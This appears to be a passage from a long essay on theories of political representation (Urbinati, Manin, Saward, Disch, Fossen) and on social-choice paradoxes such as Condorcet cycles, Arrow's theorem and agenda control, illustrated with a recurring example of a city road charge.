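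This rule is looser than binding instructions but stricter than Burke's, since he asked constituents to trust his judgment about the whole nation. It resembles Mansbridge's selection model, in which voters choose someone who already shares their aims. Urbinati puts more weight on parties, because a party gives a councillor colleagues, members and a programme that tie her to people outside the chamber. The rule works less well for voters who chose her for some other promise, because the ballot did not record their reason.

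### Manin's mixed regime

Manin, who wrote with Przeworski and Stokes on elections and accountability, finds representative government less democratic than Urbinati does. He sums up its structure in four principles:

- Recurring elections decide who governs.
- Those who govern keep some independence from voters' wishes and from their own platforms.
- Citizens may voice opinions and grievances at any time.
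- Public decisions must undergo trial by discussion. Discussion tests decisions but does not make them.

Manin calls the result a mixed regime, after the mixed constitutions of Aristotle and Polybius. It is democratic in that every citizen can help to remove a government, but undemocratic in that elites govern and need not do what citizens want. By "elites" Manin means people who stand out in some way that voters value, rightly or wrongly, and not people who really are better than others. Candidates win by standing out in this way, so elections always favour unusual people. Voters decide which qualities count, and they may simply prefer someone who argues well for opinions they share. Manin presents this as a description, and told Landemore that accepting it does not commit anyone to thinking that elites should rule.

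Urbinati accepts Manin's four principles and adds advocacy and representativity, which she thinks universal suffrage and organised parties brought in. She also agrees with him that representation is more than a substitute for direct democracy. In *Representative Democracy*, Urbinati (2006) takes as her guide Thomas Paine's remark that "Athens, by representation, would have surpassed her own democracy". But she denies that the system is partly aristocratic by nature. Manin holds that the founders set it up in opposition to government by the people and that its main institutions have not changed, and Urbinati offers Condorcet's plan as a counterexample.

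Manin's account fits the revolutionary period better, because the revolutionaries rejected Condorcet's plan and the governments that followed were closer to Sieyès's model. Urbinati is more persuasive about what has happened since. Mass parties and universal suffrage changed how citizens could use Manin's third principle, even though its wording could have stayed the same.

The disagreement is partly about what to call "democratic", but it also has a practical side. Suppose 20,000 residents sign a petition against the road charge, and the council files it without a reply. Under Manin's principles, the system is working, because residents have used their freedom of opinion and the council has used its independence. He sees an advantage in leaving open how much weight officials must give to public opinion, because this lets governments adapt. For Urbinati, a council that regularly treated residents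 this way would no longer represent the city, even if it won the next election.

### How failure could be recognised

Urbinati then needs a way to tell when representation has failed. She seems to rule one out when she tells Landemore in an interview that the disconnection people sometimes feel from their representatives is an opinion that nobody can measure. But in a note to her article on Rousseau, she says that the strength of citizens' participation can be diagnosed, though it can hardly be calculated like votes. A doctor can diagnose an illness from several symptoms without having one number for health, and Urbinati's writings and interview describe enough symptoms of failed representation to attempt something similar.

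Some signs that representation is failing concern the conditions under which people form opinions. If a few donors pay for most campaigns, or one company owns most of the news, citizens cannot judge on equal terms. Other signs concern the representatives, who may have become unrecognisable to the people who elected them, or may all come from one part of society. Protest is another sign. Urbinati calls participation a way to check that representation is working, since even a riot may draw attention to opinions that nobody in office had heard. The politicians' response is just as informative, since they may treat the riot purely as a matter for the police or start to argue about the problem behind it.

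She also judges representation by its results. Landemore asked her to rank the United States, France and Italy by how representative they were. She declined, but said that Italy had made its best laws in the 1970s, on divorce, abortion, health care and family life, because parliament then reflected society's demand for change. Landemore pointed out that she was judging results, not procedures. This is the weakest of her signs of representation, because Urbinati approves of these laws. An Italian who opposed divorce could look at the same decade and conclude that parliament no longer responded to citizens.

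If 60 per cent of residents opposed the road charge and the council adopted it, the council failed by the standard of responsiveness. A researcher following Urbinati would also check who paid for the campaign on each side and who owns the local paper. She would ask whether any party took up the opponents' case, whether the council answered their main arguments, and whether they still had a realistic chance of reversing the decision. If the opponents had a fair hearing on these terms and lost, the city's representation could be sound despite the poll. Without such a hearing, the council could fail to represent residents even if 60 per cent of them supported the charge.

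So Urbinati's remark about measurement is too strong. Anyone can count donations, newspapers and women on party lists, but it is much harder to measure how much the nurse's letter influenced the council. Urbinati also gives no rule for weighing the signs when they conflict, so two careful observers could examine the same city and disagree.

Manin sets a higher bar and would speak of a crisis of representation only if some change were inconsistent with the system's basic principles. He noted that turnout has fallen only slightly since 1945 and rises again when an election is close and important. Citizens who distrust politicians are also more likely than average to take part in politics. He saw the riots around Paris as a failure of French policy towards the people who lived there, not of representation. His standard avoids false alarms, but under it, even thirty years of neglect of a group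 by every government would not count as evidence against the system.

### Populism and the leader as the people

Urbinati's clearest case of failed representation is populism in power. In *Nadia Urbinati on Populism, Representation, and Rhetoric*, Ballacci (2024) explains that Urbinati lists it among three "disfigurations" of democracy. The other two are the attempt to replace opinion with expert knowledge, and plebiscitary politics, in which citizens mostly watch and acclaim a leader. A disfigured democracy may still hold elections and formally respect the rules.

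In ordinary representation, as Urbinati describes it, parties carry conflicting claims from society into the state, and each accepts that it speaks for only part of the people. A populist leader instead claims to embody the whole people. Because actual citizens disagree with one another, he has to separate a "true" people from them. His opponents then fall outside the true people, so he need not answer them. Holding him to account also makes little sense, because the people would only be holding itself to account. Urbinati argues that populists in office start to treat state institutions as their own property and strengthen the executive at parliament's expense. She finds an earlier version of this idea of leadership in Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who wanted a leader to embody the unity of the masses and blamed parliaments for letting social conflict into the state.

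A mayor who wins 54 per cent of the vote might announce that the city has spoken on the road charge, and that anyone still complaining is no real resident. A nurse who still objects to the charge keeps all her legal rights, including the right to vote next time and to write letters, but the mayor has denied that her criticism is part of what the city thinks. Will and judgment have merged in one person, which is why Urbinati calls this a disfigurement of democracy even when the votes were fair.

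Manin agreed in 2007 that a leader who claims to embody the whole community violates representation. He did not think this was happening in established democracies, where several leaders still competed and parties still chose and financed them. Urbinati was already more worried because she thought weaker parties would leave citizens more exposed to whoever controlled the media.

The mayor's case is easy because he says openly that his critics do not belong. Most politicians are less direct, and nearly all divide the world into good people and bad ones at some point in a campaign. Ballacci, who is largely sympathetic to Urbinati, builds his main criticism on this. He argues that she gives rhetoric a large role in politics but never works out what it is or how it operates. In *Me the People*, her 2019 book on populism, she writes that the contrast between "we are good" and "they are bad" drives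 all partisan groups, differing only in intensity and style, and that populist rhetoric and party rhetoric are hard to tell apart. Yet much of her case against populists rests on how they speak, and on the irrational identification with a leader that their speeches encourage. Ballacci finds it unclear whether she thinks the populist style hides an undemocratic ideology or is itself undemocratic.

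Urbinati replied in the same journal issue that all partisan politics uses rhetoric, and that telling its kinds apart is difficult but not impossible. She had not tried to do so because her books were about what populism does to procedures and institutions. She then proposed distinguishing rhetoric that draws citizens into developing policy proposals from rhetoric that aims to make them follow, on faith, people who have planned their support in advance. Conspiracy theories are her example of the second kind, since they define the people and their enemies from the start. She also used Aristotle's three means of persuasion (argument, the speaker's character and the audience's emotions). She thinks democratic parties at their best have balanced the three, while populists rely mostly on character and emotion.

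The reply concedes most of what Ballacci wanted, and the test is usable. One leaflet says that the charge will cost a night nurse £1,200 a year and invites her to a meeting about exemptions. Another says that the council and its friends in the tram company have always hated drivers. The first gives her a claim to check and a way to take part, whereas the second encourages her to see the council and the company as enemies. But many real leaflets do both, and a tram company might in fact have paid the council. Ballacci does not expect a clear-cut rule either. He thinks each case needs careful interpretation to tell one kind of rhetoric from the other, and he quotes Urbinati's own view, borrowed from Pitkin, that democratic legitimacy is a matter of degree.

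He also presses Urbinati on a point that matters beyond populism. She accepts that representatives partly create the constituencies they speak for. If they do, rhetoric can form groups as well as win support for causes people already have. Drivers who had never thought of themselves as a group may become one after reading the second leaflet, and the politician who wrote it can then truthfully tell the council that she speaks for them.

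## The view that representation shapes what citizens want

Constructivists argue that every representative helps to form the group they speak for, as a politician does when turning scattered drivers into a political group. As early as 1651, Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that a multitude becomes one person only when one person represents it.

Modern constructivists often begin by criticising Pitkin. Michael Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argues that she examined the representative closely but took the represented for granted. He finds the same fault in the dispute between delegates and trustees, where both sides assume that a constituency has fixed interests which a representative can know. A councillor, for example, has to decide whether her ward is mainly made up of drivers, parents worried about asthma or night workers before she can act for it. Saward writes that representatives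 have to read interests into a constituency more than they read them off it.

### The five parts of a representative claim

Saward therefore treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and others may accept or reject, whereas most people treat it as a fact that an election produces. He gives an example from the British general election of 2005. Michael Howard, who led the Conservative opposition, and his advisers depicted the British people as deeply concerned about immigration. Saward's five parts fit the claim as follows:

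- The *maker* puts the claim forward. Howard and his advisers did this together.
- The *subject* is whoever the maker offers as the representative, in this case Howard and his party.
- The *object* is the maker's picture of the people to be represented: a nation deeply concerned about immigration.
- The *referent* is those people themselves, whatever else is true of them. Some were worried about immigration, some were immigrants, and some cared more about hospitals.
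- The *audience* is whoever the maker hopes to convince, which here meant the voters.

Saward compares the object to a Rembrandt self-portrait, which depicts Rembrandt but is not the man himself. A politician could have described the same people in several ways. Howard's description of the nation suited him because a nation worried about immigration would need a leader who promised to control it. Such a claim describes both the voters and the candidate, and each description supports the other.

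Saward says that makers can only build claims from "ready mades", meaning ideas that the audience already recognises, and that people can always *read back* a claim by disputing how it describes them. By his account, much of Howard's audience did not accept the claim. The election result is weak evidence for this, since someone could have been very worried about immigration and still voted Labour because of the economy.

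Many claims are so familiar that nobody notices them. In *Making Representations* (2012), a comment on Saward, Simon Thompson imagines an MP who says that a policy won't go down well with the hard-working families in her constituency. She seems to be reporting their opinion, but she is also portraying them as decent and respectable, unlike the politicians who proposed the policy.

People who make these claims need not hold office, and they can make them about someone else. For example, a campaigner might tell Western politicians that the singer Bono symbolises the needs of heavily indebted countries. Nobody has voted for Bono, and the audience does not include the people he is supposed to stand for.

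### Disch on mobilising constituencies

Lisa Disch, a political scientist at the University of Michigan who has also sat on Ann Arbor's city council, points out that only a fraction of the public knows enough about the available policies to tell a representative which one to adopt (*Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership*, Democracy Paradox podcast, 2022). Most people have broad leanings. During a campaign they hear a slogan such as "Medicare for All", and learn from it what the election is about, what the sides are and why they should vote. Disch calls this *mobilisation*, and thinks representation is working properly when it happens.

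In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Disch (2011) describes a dilemma for political scientists, who expect democracies to respond to citizens' preferences but find that those preferences depend on context. She blames the expectation rather than the citizens. She therefore rejects congruence between policy and preferences as a test of democratic representation, since a council whose policy matches residents' preferences may have helped to form those preferences.

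Disch also makes an argument based on equality. She thinks that large numbers of people rarely organise themselves, and that the very wealthy are most likely to do so, when they feel that their property is under threat. A council that waited for groups to come forward would hear from the haulage company long before it heard from the hospital cleaners. Somebody usually has to tell the cleaners that they have a common problem and that the council could solve it. Her example of a good result is unleaded petrol. She says that ordinary Americans in the 1970s were not thinking about the lead in their fuel on their own. Other people took up the issue and persuaded them to pay more for petrol without it.

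Disch allows that ideas can come from below, but she thinks even movements that reject leaders make representative claims. The Occupy Wall Street protesters of 2011 called themselves "the 99%". Disch considers this false as a statement about the world's poor, since many of the protesters were well off by global standards. The slogan still gave people a picture of society in which they had a place.

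In Disch's view, representatives face what she calls the *constituency paradox*. Citizens want to control their representatives, but also want them to be creative enough to change what citizens think is worth fighting for. A representative who does her job well therefore defers to wishes she is also trying to change.

The argument against congruence proves less than Disch wants. If politicians have some influence on opinion, a match between policy and opinion is weak evidence of good representation, but a mismatch can still be strong evidence of bad representation. Suppose the council campaigns for the road charge for two years, 60 per cent of residents still oppose it, and the council adopts it anyway. The council tried to change residents' minds and failed, so it can hardly dismiss their opposition as a product of politicians' influence. A match is weaker evidence the more politicians can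 move opinion, and researchers have run experiments to test how far they can.

### What every claim leaves out

A politician who portrays people as one thing has to ignore much else about them. If a councillor says that hard-working families cannot afford the charge, that description leaves out the nurse's retired neighbour, who never drives and mildly favours it. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that representation always makes some groups present in politics and others absent.

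Dovi matches three ways of being present where decisions are made, which are attending, speaking and voting, with three kinds of absence, which are *vacancies*, *silences* and *stoppages*. There is a vacancy if no cleaner sits on the council or can get to its meetings, a silence if a councillor who knows about the cleaners' shifts never mentions them, and a stoppage if she could force a vote on exempting them and does not. Absence can also serve the people represented, for example when councillors stay away to deny the council a quorum for a measure that would hurt their wards.

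Groups that claim to speak for the excluded also leave people out. In *Representation as Proposition*, Samuel Hayat (2019) recalls how black feminists in the United States, among them the writer bell hooks, challenged the early feminist movement for treating the experience of white American women as that of American women in general. They wanted a different picture of who women were, but did not want to abandon the idea of a women's movement.

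If every claim leaves something out, a councillor is not at fault merely for making an incomplete one. It is more useful to ask whether the same people are left out each time, and whether they can correct the claims. The retired neighbour can write to the paper, but a cleaner who works nights and speaks little English may not even know about the debate.

### The perfect manipulator

Suppose a mayor has a private arrangement with a tram company, which will profit if people stop driving into the centre. For two years he covers the city with posters showing invented figures about children's asthma. Residents who opposed a road charge come to want one, and to think of themselves as people who protect children. The mayor then introduces the charge, and eight in ten residents approve.

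By the standard of congruence, the mayor is an excellent representative. A critic who believes that residents had their own preferences before the posters went up can object that he changed them by deceit. Constructivists seem unable to make this objection, because if representation creates preferences, there was no earlier preference for him to distort, and he has done very well what all representatives do. An AI system that changed what its users wanted and then supplied it would raise the same problem.

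Constructivists recognize that representatives who can shape citizens' preferences might manipulate them. New Books Network's *Lisa Jane Disch, "Making Constituencies"*, a summary of her 2021 book, lists this worry alongside voter incompetence and false consciousness. Pitkin had seen the danger in 1967. Some theorists measured representation by whether the audience was satisfied, and Hayat quotes her warning that at the extreme this becomes "the fascist theory of representation", because leaders can satisfy people by influencing their beliefs.

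### Acceptance by the constituency

Saward's 2006 article is mainly about how claims work, although he acknowledges that they can silence people and that elites have better means of making them. He later proposed a test, which he restates in *Making Representations: Standpoint, Context, Legitimacy*. A claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. For example, the claim that Bono stands for indebted countries could become legitimate only if the people of those countries accepted it, even if Western politicians already agreed with it.

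The test lets the people concerned judge, rather than experts, and a case Hayat describes gives some reason to trust their judgment. After the revolution of 1848, France's provisional government created the Luxembourg Commission to represent the workers of Paris, hoping they would discuss social reform instead of demonstrating. In Saward's terms, the government was the maker, the Commission was the subject, and the object was a working class that deliberated peacefully. But the workers' elected delegates refused to sit until the government met their demands, and their refusal led to the first social legislation in modern France. The delegates later settled workplace disputes and helped found workers' associations.

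Hayat explains that the members drew on things the government had left out of its picture of them, such as the traditions of their trades and earlier plans for associations. A portrayal is always simpler than the people it portrays, so they have other experiences to draw on in answering it. He calls representation a *proposition* when people can judge what others say in their name, and an *imposition* when they just take on the identity they are given. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu mostly saw imposition, and wrote of spokespersons who create the groups they speak for.

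Saward's test still doesn't clearly exclude the mayor, because the residents accept his claim. To exclude him, its conditions would have to require something like access to the true asthma figures and to politicians who dispute his. Those conditions would then distinguish good representation from bad, and acceptance would contribute little. The appropriate constituency is also unclear. It could be all residents, all drivers, or commuters from outside the city who pay the charge but have no vote there, and a skilful claim-maker can influence which group counts.

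Acceptance is also hard to recognise, because residents who say nothing may agree with the mayor or may have given up. Henrik Enroth argues in *The Construction of What?* that constructivists have an underdeveloped idea of how people take up the claims others make about them, which leaves judgment and agency in representation poorly understood. Hayat proposes looking for visible signs that people have tested a claim, and being suspicious of any agreement that nobody has ever disputed. A lack of dispute is a good reason to investigate the mayor but not to condemn him, since nearly everyone would also agree, without much dispute, that drinking water should be free of lead.

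### A political system open to challenge

In a 2011 article, Disch proposes judging the political system as a whole by its *reflexivity*, roughly how far it encourages people to challenge what representatives say and do, and takes their challenges into account. Somebody applying this test to the mayor would ask whether a rival party had the money and the motive to check his figures, whether the local paper would have printed the results, and whether the council would have had to reopen the decision. If not, the city's political system failed the test, however happy the residents are. An investigator can answer these questions without knowing what residents would have wanted if nobody had influenced them, which is an advantage over Saward's test.

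But a manipulator's competitors will expose him only if they gain by it. If the tram company pays both parties, neither will mention it. And if one party invents asthma figures while the other invents a plot against drivers, the residents will hear the parties challenge each other but may still end up choosing between two falsehoods.

Disch distinguishes mobilising people from manipulating them. In the interview, her example of manipulation comes from the journalist Mark Danner's account of how the American and British governments went to war in Iraq. According to Danner, their leaders had already agreed on war, but acted as if an ultimatum to Saddam Hussein and a search for weapons would decide the matter. Disch considers this worse than lying, because the leaders staged a whole process for the public to see. Both countries had opposition parties and a free press at the time, so deception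 on this scale can happen even in a competitive system.

Disch's reason for condemning the leaders is awkward for her theory. She says that they got the public to agree to something it might not otherwise have thought worth the money or the lives. This judges what people accepted by what they would have thought without the deception. She could answer that honest politicians would have shaped people's views as well. But she would then have to explain why citizens are better represented when honest politicians shape their views, and openness to challenge does not explain that by itself.

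### Acting for someone and portraying someone

Thomas Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019), thinks that constructivists have confused two relations because English uses one word for both. When a lawyer represents her client in court, she acts for him, which is a two-term relation, *x represents y*. When she represents him in her closing statement as an innocent bystander, she portrays him, which is a three-term relation, *x represents y as z*. The prosecutor also portrays the client, perhaps as a thief, but does not act for him.

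Saward's "object" combines the referent with the third term, which Fossen calls the *characterization*. In Howard's claim, the British people are the referent, and "deeply concerned about immigration" is the characterization. Separating the two lets us say that the represented can exist before a portrayal and still change because of it. A portrayal has to be about somebody, or rival portrayals could not conflict, but the person portrayed may respond to it. Fossen imagines a timid king who gains confidence from seeing a majestic painting of himself and begins to carry himself majestically.

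A portrayal can even help create a group. The American Declaration of Independence was issued in the name of a people that did not yet exist as a people. That people came to exist because enough individuals responded as if they belonged to it. Fossen points out that they could have refused in two ways, by saying "I'm not one of you" or "that's not who we are". When a politician tells the council that the city's drivers are under attack, the nurse can likewise deny that she is a driver in any sense that matters politically, or accept that she is one but deny that she is under attack.

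This account of portrayal leaves open how someone who acts for others should behave. On that question Fossen defends Pitkin, who wrote that the represented must come first and that the representative must be responsive to them. Disch takes this to mean that influence may run only from citizens to representatives, which is plainly not how politics works. Fossen takes it to be about justification. A representative must be able to justify what she does by the interests of the people she acts for, but they don't have to justify what they do by her interests. She must also accept that she may be wrong about their interests, and leave them able to dispute her account. A councillor who persuades the nurse to support the charge can meet both requirements.

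The mayor meets neither. He acts for the tram company, and his invented figures keep residents from finding the grounds on which they would object. Even if he had no deal with the company and sincerely believed that the charge was good for the city, but invented the figures because the true ones were dull, he would still fail, because he would have shielded his judgment from criticism. The campaign against leaded petrol also gave people a new preference, but its supporters could defend it by pointing to the health of the people who would pay. Fossen argues that Disch cannot explain why a system that encourages objections is more representative than one that lulls people into agreement, because she denies that the represented come first in any sense. His own account can explain this, because if representatives owe citizens a justification and may be mistaken about their interests, they learn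 of their mistakes through objections.

This is the best of the replies, although Fossen acknowledges that it gives no criterion for who properly represents whom. The hardest case is a manipulator who changes what people regard as their interests while telling no checkable lies and leaving every channel of complaint open. People then judge his reasons by standards that he taught them. A critic still has independent evidence about some interests, since a doctor can measure the lead in a child's blood whatever the parents believe. The critic has much less evidence if the mayor has persuaded residents that their city's greatness matters most.

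Fossen's requirement is also easier to apply to a lawyer with one client than to a councillor who represents a ward. If the charge saves the nurse forty minutes a day but costs her colleague more than he can afford, the councillor can justify her vote to only one of them by appealing to that person's interests, and she needs a different justification for the other.

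## The sceptical view that there is no collective preference to represent

A councillor whose constituents have opposed interests usually goes by what most of them want. Sceptics doubt that there is always something most of them want. They argue that even if every resident had a settled view of the road charge, and politicians had not shaped those views, the residents might still have no collective view.

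### Elections as a contest for office

The economist Joseph Schumpeter set out an early version of this view in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He attacked what he called the classical doctrine, in which the people share an idea of the common good and elect representatives to carry out their will. Schumpeter thought that people want different things, and that no argument would make them all agree on one common good. He also thought that most citizens put little effort into political questions, since one person's opinion hardly affects the result, and that politicians manufacture much of what passes for the people's will.

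Schumpeter therefore defined democracy as a method of choosing rulers, in which politicians gain the power to decide by competing for votes. This definition does not require the winners to do what voters want. He even objected to people who bombarded their representatives with letters, and would have called the nurse's letter about the charge interference, although Urbinati would say the nurse was exercising half of her political freedom by writing it.

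The American political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels revived much of this argument in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They argue against a "folk theory" in which voters have policy preferences and elect governments to act on them. In their account, most people vote out of group identity and party loyalty, and often take their policy views from their party. They also argue that voters punish governments for recent hardship, including droughts that no government caused.

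In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, instead raised doubts mainly about combining citizens' rankings of the options. These doubts would remain even if every citizen were well informed and ranked all the options clearly.

### Condorcet's cycle

Suppose the city can afford one traffic scheme, and three residents rank the options as follows.

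| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired neighbour | Charge | Tram | Bypass |
| Nurse | Tram | Bypass | Charge |
| Shopkeeper | Bypass | Charge | Tram |

The neighbour and the shopkeeper prefer the charge to the tram. The neighbour and the nurse prefer the tram to the bypass. The nurse and the shopkeeper prefer the bypass to the charge, although the first two results suggest that the charge should beat the bypass. Whichever scheme the council picks, two of the three residents would have preferred the same alternative. Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. None of the schemes is what is now called a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every rival one against one.

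If the council votes on two schemes at a time and drops the loser, the scheme that enters last wins. A chair who wants the tram can hold the first vote between the bypass and the charge. The bypass wins that vote and then loses to the tram.

Cycles are possible because three majorities need not have a member in common. Any two majorities of the same electorate must share at least one person, but none of these residents belongs to all three. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) shows that this lies behind several voting paradoxes. With an odd number of voters, majority decisions on yes-or-no questions are certain to respect a consistency rule only if the rule can be split into conditions that each involve at most two questions.

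The problem remains if we combine people's judgments instead of their preferences. Suppose three councillors agree that the city should adopt the charge only if traffic fumes are dangerous and the charge would reduce them. The first accepts both claims and votes for the charge. The second accepts only that the fumes are dangerous, and the third accepts only that the charge would reduce them, so both vote against it. The council therefore rejects the charge even though a majority accepts each reason for it. Grandi calls this the discursive dilemma. It is awkward for anyone who, like Pitkin, wants representatives to justify what they do, because the council as a body has no consistent set of reasons to give.

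### A party that wins with unpopular policies

Two political scientists named a paradox after Moisei Ostrogorski, a Russian writer who criticised party government in 1902. In the version below, party Y supports a road charge, a tram line and longer library hours, party X opposes all three, and each voter chooses the party she agrees with on more of these issues.

| Voter | Road charge | Tram line | Library hours | Vote |
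|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | X | X | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | X | X | Y | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 |

X wins the election and can block three policies that each have majority support. Nine of the fifteen opinions in the table favour Y, but six of those nine belong to two people, who have only two votes between them. Fritsch and Wattenhofer's example with nine voters and seven topics works the same way.

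Large majorities make this less likely. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), a platform that takes the popular side on every issue cannot lose to its exact opposite if the majorities average at least three-quarters of voters. In the table they are only 60 per cent.

Ostrogorski's argument supported methods closer to direct democracy, but voting on each issue separately can also produce a bad outcome. Suppose each of three residents wants a different pair of the three projects. Every project then passes by two votes to one, and the city adopts all three, a package that nobody voted for and that it may not be able to afford.

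### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn individual rankings into a collective one without such trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their now standard form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure must work whatever rankings people turn out to have. Three options allow 13 rankings, counting ties, so with three residents it has to handle 2,197 combinations.
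- *Social ordering*: the result must rank the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never in a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers the tram to the bypass, the collective ranking must put the tram higher.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there must be no person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if nobody changes her mind about the tram against the bypass, the collective ranking of those two must stay the same, even if people change their minds about the charge.

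Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails only the second.

Other methods violate independence. In a Borda count over three options, each voter gives two points to her first choice and one to her second. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives an example in which 60 per cent of voters rank the options A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Suppose there are 100 voters, and A is the charge, B the tram and C the bypass. The tram wins with 140 points to the charge's 120, although 60 voters prefer the charge to the tram. If the other 40 then move the bypass from second place to last, the charge rises to 160 points and wins, although no voter has changed her ranking of the charge relative to the tram.

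Whether this is a fault depends on whether voters' rankings of the bypass give the council useful information. They might, since voters who put even the bypass above the charge may dislike the charge strongly. The political theorist Gerry Mackie, whose argument the encyclopedia summarises, thinks the name of Arrow's condition is misleading. In the American presidential election of 2000, the condition would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to compare Al Gore with George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. The main argument for the condition is that methods which break it invite tactical voting, since supporters of the tram can help it by ranking the charge last even when that isn't their real preference.

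Arrow also considered only procedures that use rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. If voters can grade the options on a shared scale, his theorem no longer rules out every procedure. But anyone using those grades to make a collective choice has to trust that different voters mean the same thing by "good".

### Controlling the agenda

Most public decisions involve more than one quantity, such as the size of the charge and the amount spent on buses. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that a series of majority votes on such decisions can generally lead from almost any outcome to almost any other. In a small example, three wards with one councillor each share £12 million, and the councillor for East chairs the meeting and chooses the proposals.

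| Stage | North (£m) | South (£m) | East (£m) | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| First vote | 6 | 6 | 0 | North and South |
| Second vote | 7 | 0 | 5 | North and East |
| Third vote | 0 | 1 | 11 | South and East |

Every step wins a majority, and North and South end up with £1 million between them instead of £8 million. By McKelvey's result, a chair can even design a series of votes that ends with an option everyone likes less than another available one.

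But the chair's control depends heavily on the rules and on how her colleagues vote. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that she must know everyone's preferences and that the others must not look ahead. If the councillor for South foresaw the third vote, he would vote against the first proposal. British and American parliamentary procedure also normally puts the existing arrangement to the vote last. East's final proposal would then have to beat the equal split directly, and it would lose by two votes to one.

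Feld and colleagues also studied a model in which each voter has a favourite point on a map of possible policies and prefers policies closer to it. They drew the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the favourite points in half. When this circle is small, the chair needs a long and erratic series of votes to move policy away from the centre of opinion. She still has some power under ordinary procedure, because she can pick the proposal she likes best among those that beat the existing arrangement. For example, East could win with a proposal that gives nothing to North, £5 million to South and £7 million to itself.

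### Riker's conclusion

Riker used these results to argue against what he called populism. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, he defined populism as the belief that the will of the people ought to be policy and that people are free when their wishes are law. This definition is broader than Urbinati's and includes many people who simply want governments to respond to citizens.

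Riker's argument starts from the fact that different voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. Arrow's theorem suggests that no rule is good enough to settle which winner is right. If majorities cycle, the result depends on who sets the agenda or votes tactically. Because nobody can tell a manipulated result from an honest one, Riker concluded that even honest results are meaningless. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013) quotes his claim that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

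In its place, Riker defended what he called liberalism, which requires only that citizens be able to remove officials they dislike. He did not claim they would do this wisely. The blog post *Quotation of the Day…* (DBx, 2021) reproduces a passage from John Mueller in which Riker describes elections as an "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". Riker thought such a veto could still help prevent tyranny.

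The argument's weak step is inferring what does happen from what could. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, a blog post, accuses Riker of treating mere possibility as reality. Riker also offered historical cases, so his argument depends heavily on whether they hold up.

### Lincoln and the Wilmot Proviso

In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) re-examined every serious example of cycling and instability he could find. He argued that cycles, agenda control and tactical voting are not harmful, frequent or incurable enough to count against democracy.

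Riker's best-known case is the US presidential election of 1860, which Abraham Lincoln won. Riker estimated how voters ranked the four candidates and found a cycle among the top three. He attributed it to a long effort by Lincoln's side to split the Democratic majority over slavery. In Mackie's analysis, Stephen Douglas, the northern Democrat, wins under five voting rules, including head-to-head comparison and the Borda count. But Douglas came last in the electoral college, which Lincoln won with about 40 per cent of the popular vote.

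If Mackie is right, the voters of 1860 had a collective favourite, but the electoral system produced a different winner. That counts against Riker's claim that there was no popular will to find. It also supports his claim that the voting rule can decide the winner. But when five rules agree and one does not, it makes more sense to blame that rule than voting in general.

Another of Riker's cases is the Wilmot Proviso of 1846. President Polk had asked Congress for money to begin acquiring the northern half of Mexico, and northern Democrats moved an amendment to ban slavery there. Riker saw a cycle among granting the money with the ban, granting it without the ban, and doing nothing. Mackie's chapter *Unmanipulating the manipulation* disputes this. Such cycles are hard to prove from voting records, because an amendment procedure with three options requires only two votes. Historians have to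 guess how members would have voted on the remaining pair, and whether there was a cycle can depend on that guess.

*Can Populism Be Defended*, a review of the debate, calls Mackie's book a powerful indictment of scholars for repeating poorly founded empirical claims because they fitted a prevailing opinion. The review finds him less convincing on why Riker was wrong in theory. This seems fair, since historical evidence cannot refute Arrow's theorem, though it can show how often voters have the kind of preferences that cause the problems the theorem identifies.

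### Preferences with a single peak

The economist Duncan Black found in 1948 that cycles disappear if people's preferences are *single-peaked*. Suppose the council has settled on a road charge and must choose the daily fee. Five residents have favourite fees of £0, £2, £5, £8 and £12, and each likes a fee less the further it moves from her favourite in either direction. A fee of £5, the middle resident's favourite, then beats any alternative. The residents who favour £0, £2 and £5 prefer it to £8, and those who favour £5, £8 and £12 prefer it to £2. The residents still disagree about the fee, but they agree that the options run from low to high.

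One unusual resident can break the pattern in a small group. Suppose only three people vote, on fees of £0, £5 and £12. The first prefers lower fees. The second likes £5 best, then £12, then £0. The third likes £12 best because it would clear the roads, and likes £5 least because he would pay and still sit in traffic. In majority votes between each pair, £0 beats £5, £5 beats £12, and £12 beats £0.

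### How often majorities cycle

Barbaro and Kurella looked for cycles in surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. More than 424,000 respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers turned these ratings into rankings. They found no cycle that left an election without a Condorcet winner in 212 parliamentary elections, and one in 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. The Peruvian cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for groups it under-represented. They also checked all 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates and found cycles in 5.

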